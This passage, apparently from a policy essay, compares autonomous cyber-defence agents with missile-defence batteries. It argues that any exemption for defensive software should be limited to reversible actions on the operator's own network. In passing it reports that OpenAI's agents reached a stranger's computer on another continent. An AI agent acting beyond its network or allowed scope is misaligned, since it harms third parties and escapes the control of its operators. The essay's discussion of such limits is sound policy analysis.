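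The term "local" is just as difficult to apply to cyber agents. A Patriot battery can hit only what comes within range, but an agent with an internet connection can reach a stranger's computer on another continent, as OpenAI's agents did. CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed millions of machines around the world, whereas a faulty battery endangers one area. A battery's software also usually changes slowly enough for the army to test each version, while the model behind a cyber agent may be only a few months old.

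Other differences favour software. Many of an agent's actions can be undone, unlike an interception. A security team can also test an agent in shadow mode on real traffic. An air-defence crew can run the same kind of test with friendly aircraft, but it gets very little practice with real missiles.

An exemption for defensive software would therefore need its own conditions. It could cover the low-risk, reversible actions that Krell of Suzu Labs would approve in advance, as long as they stay on the operator's own network and cannot interrupt a service that people's safety depends on.
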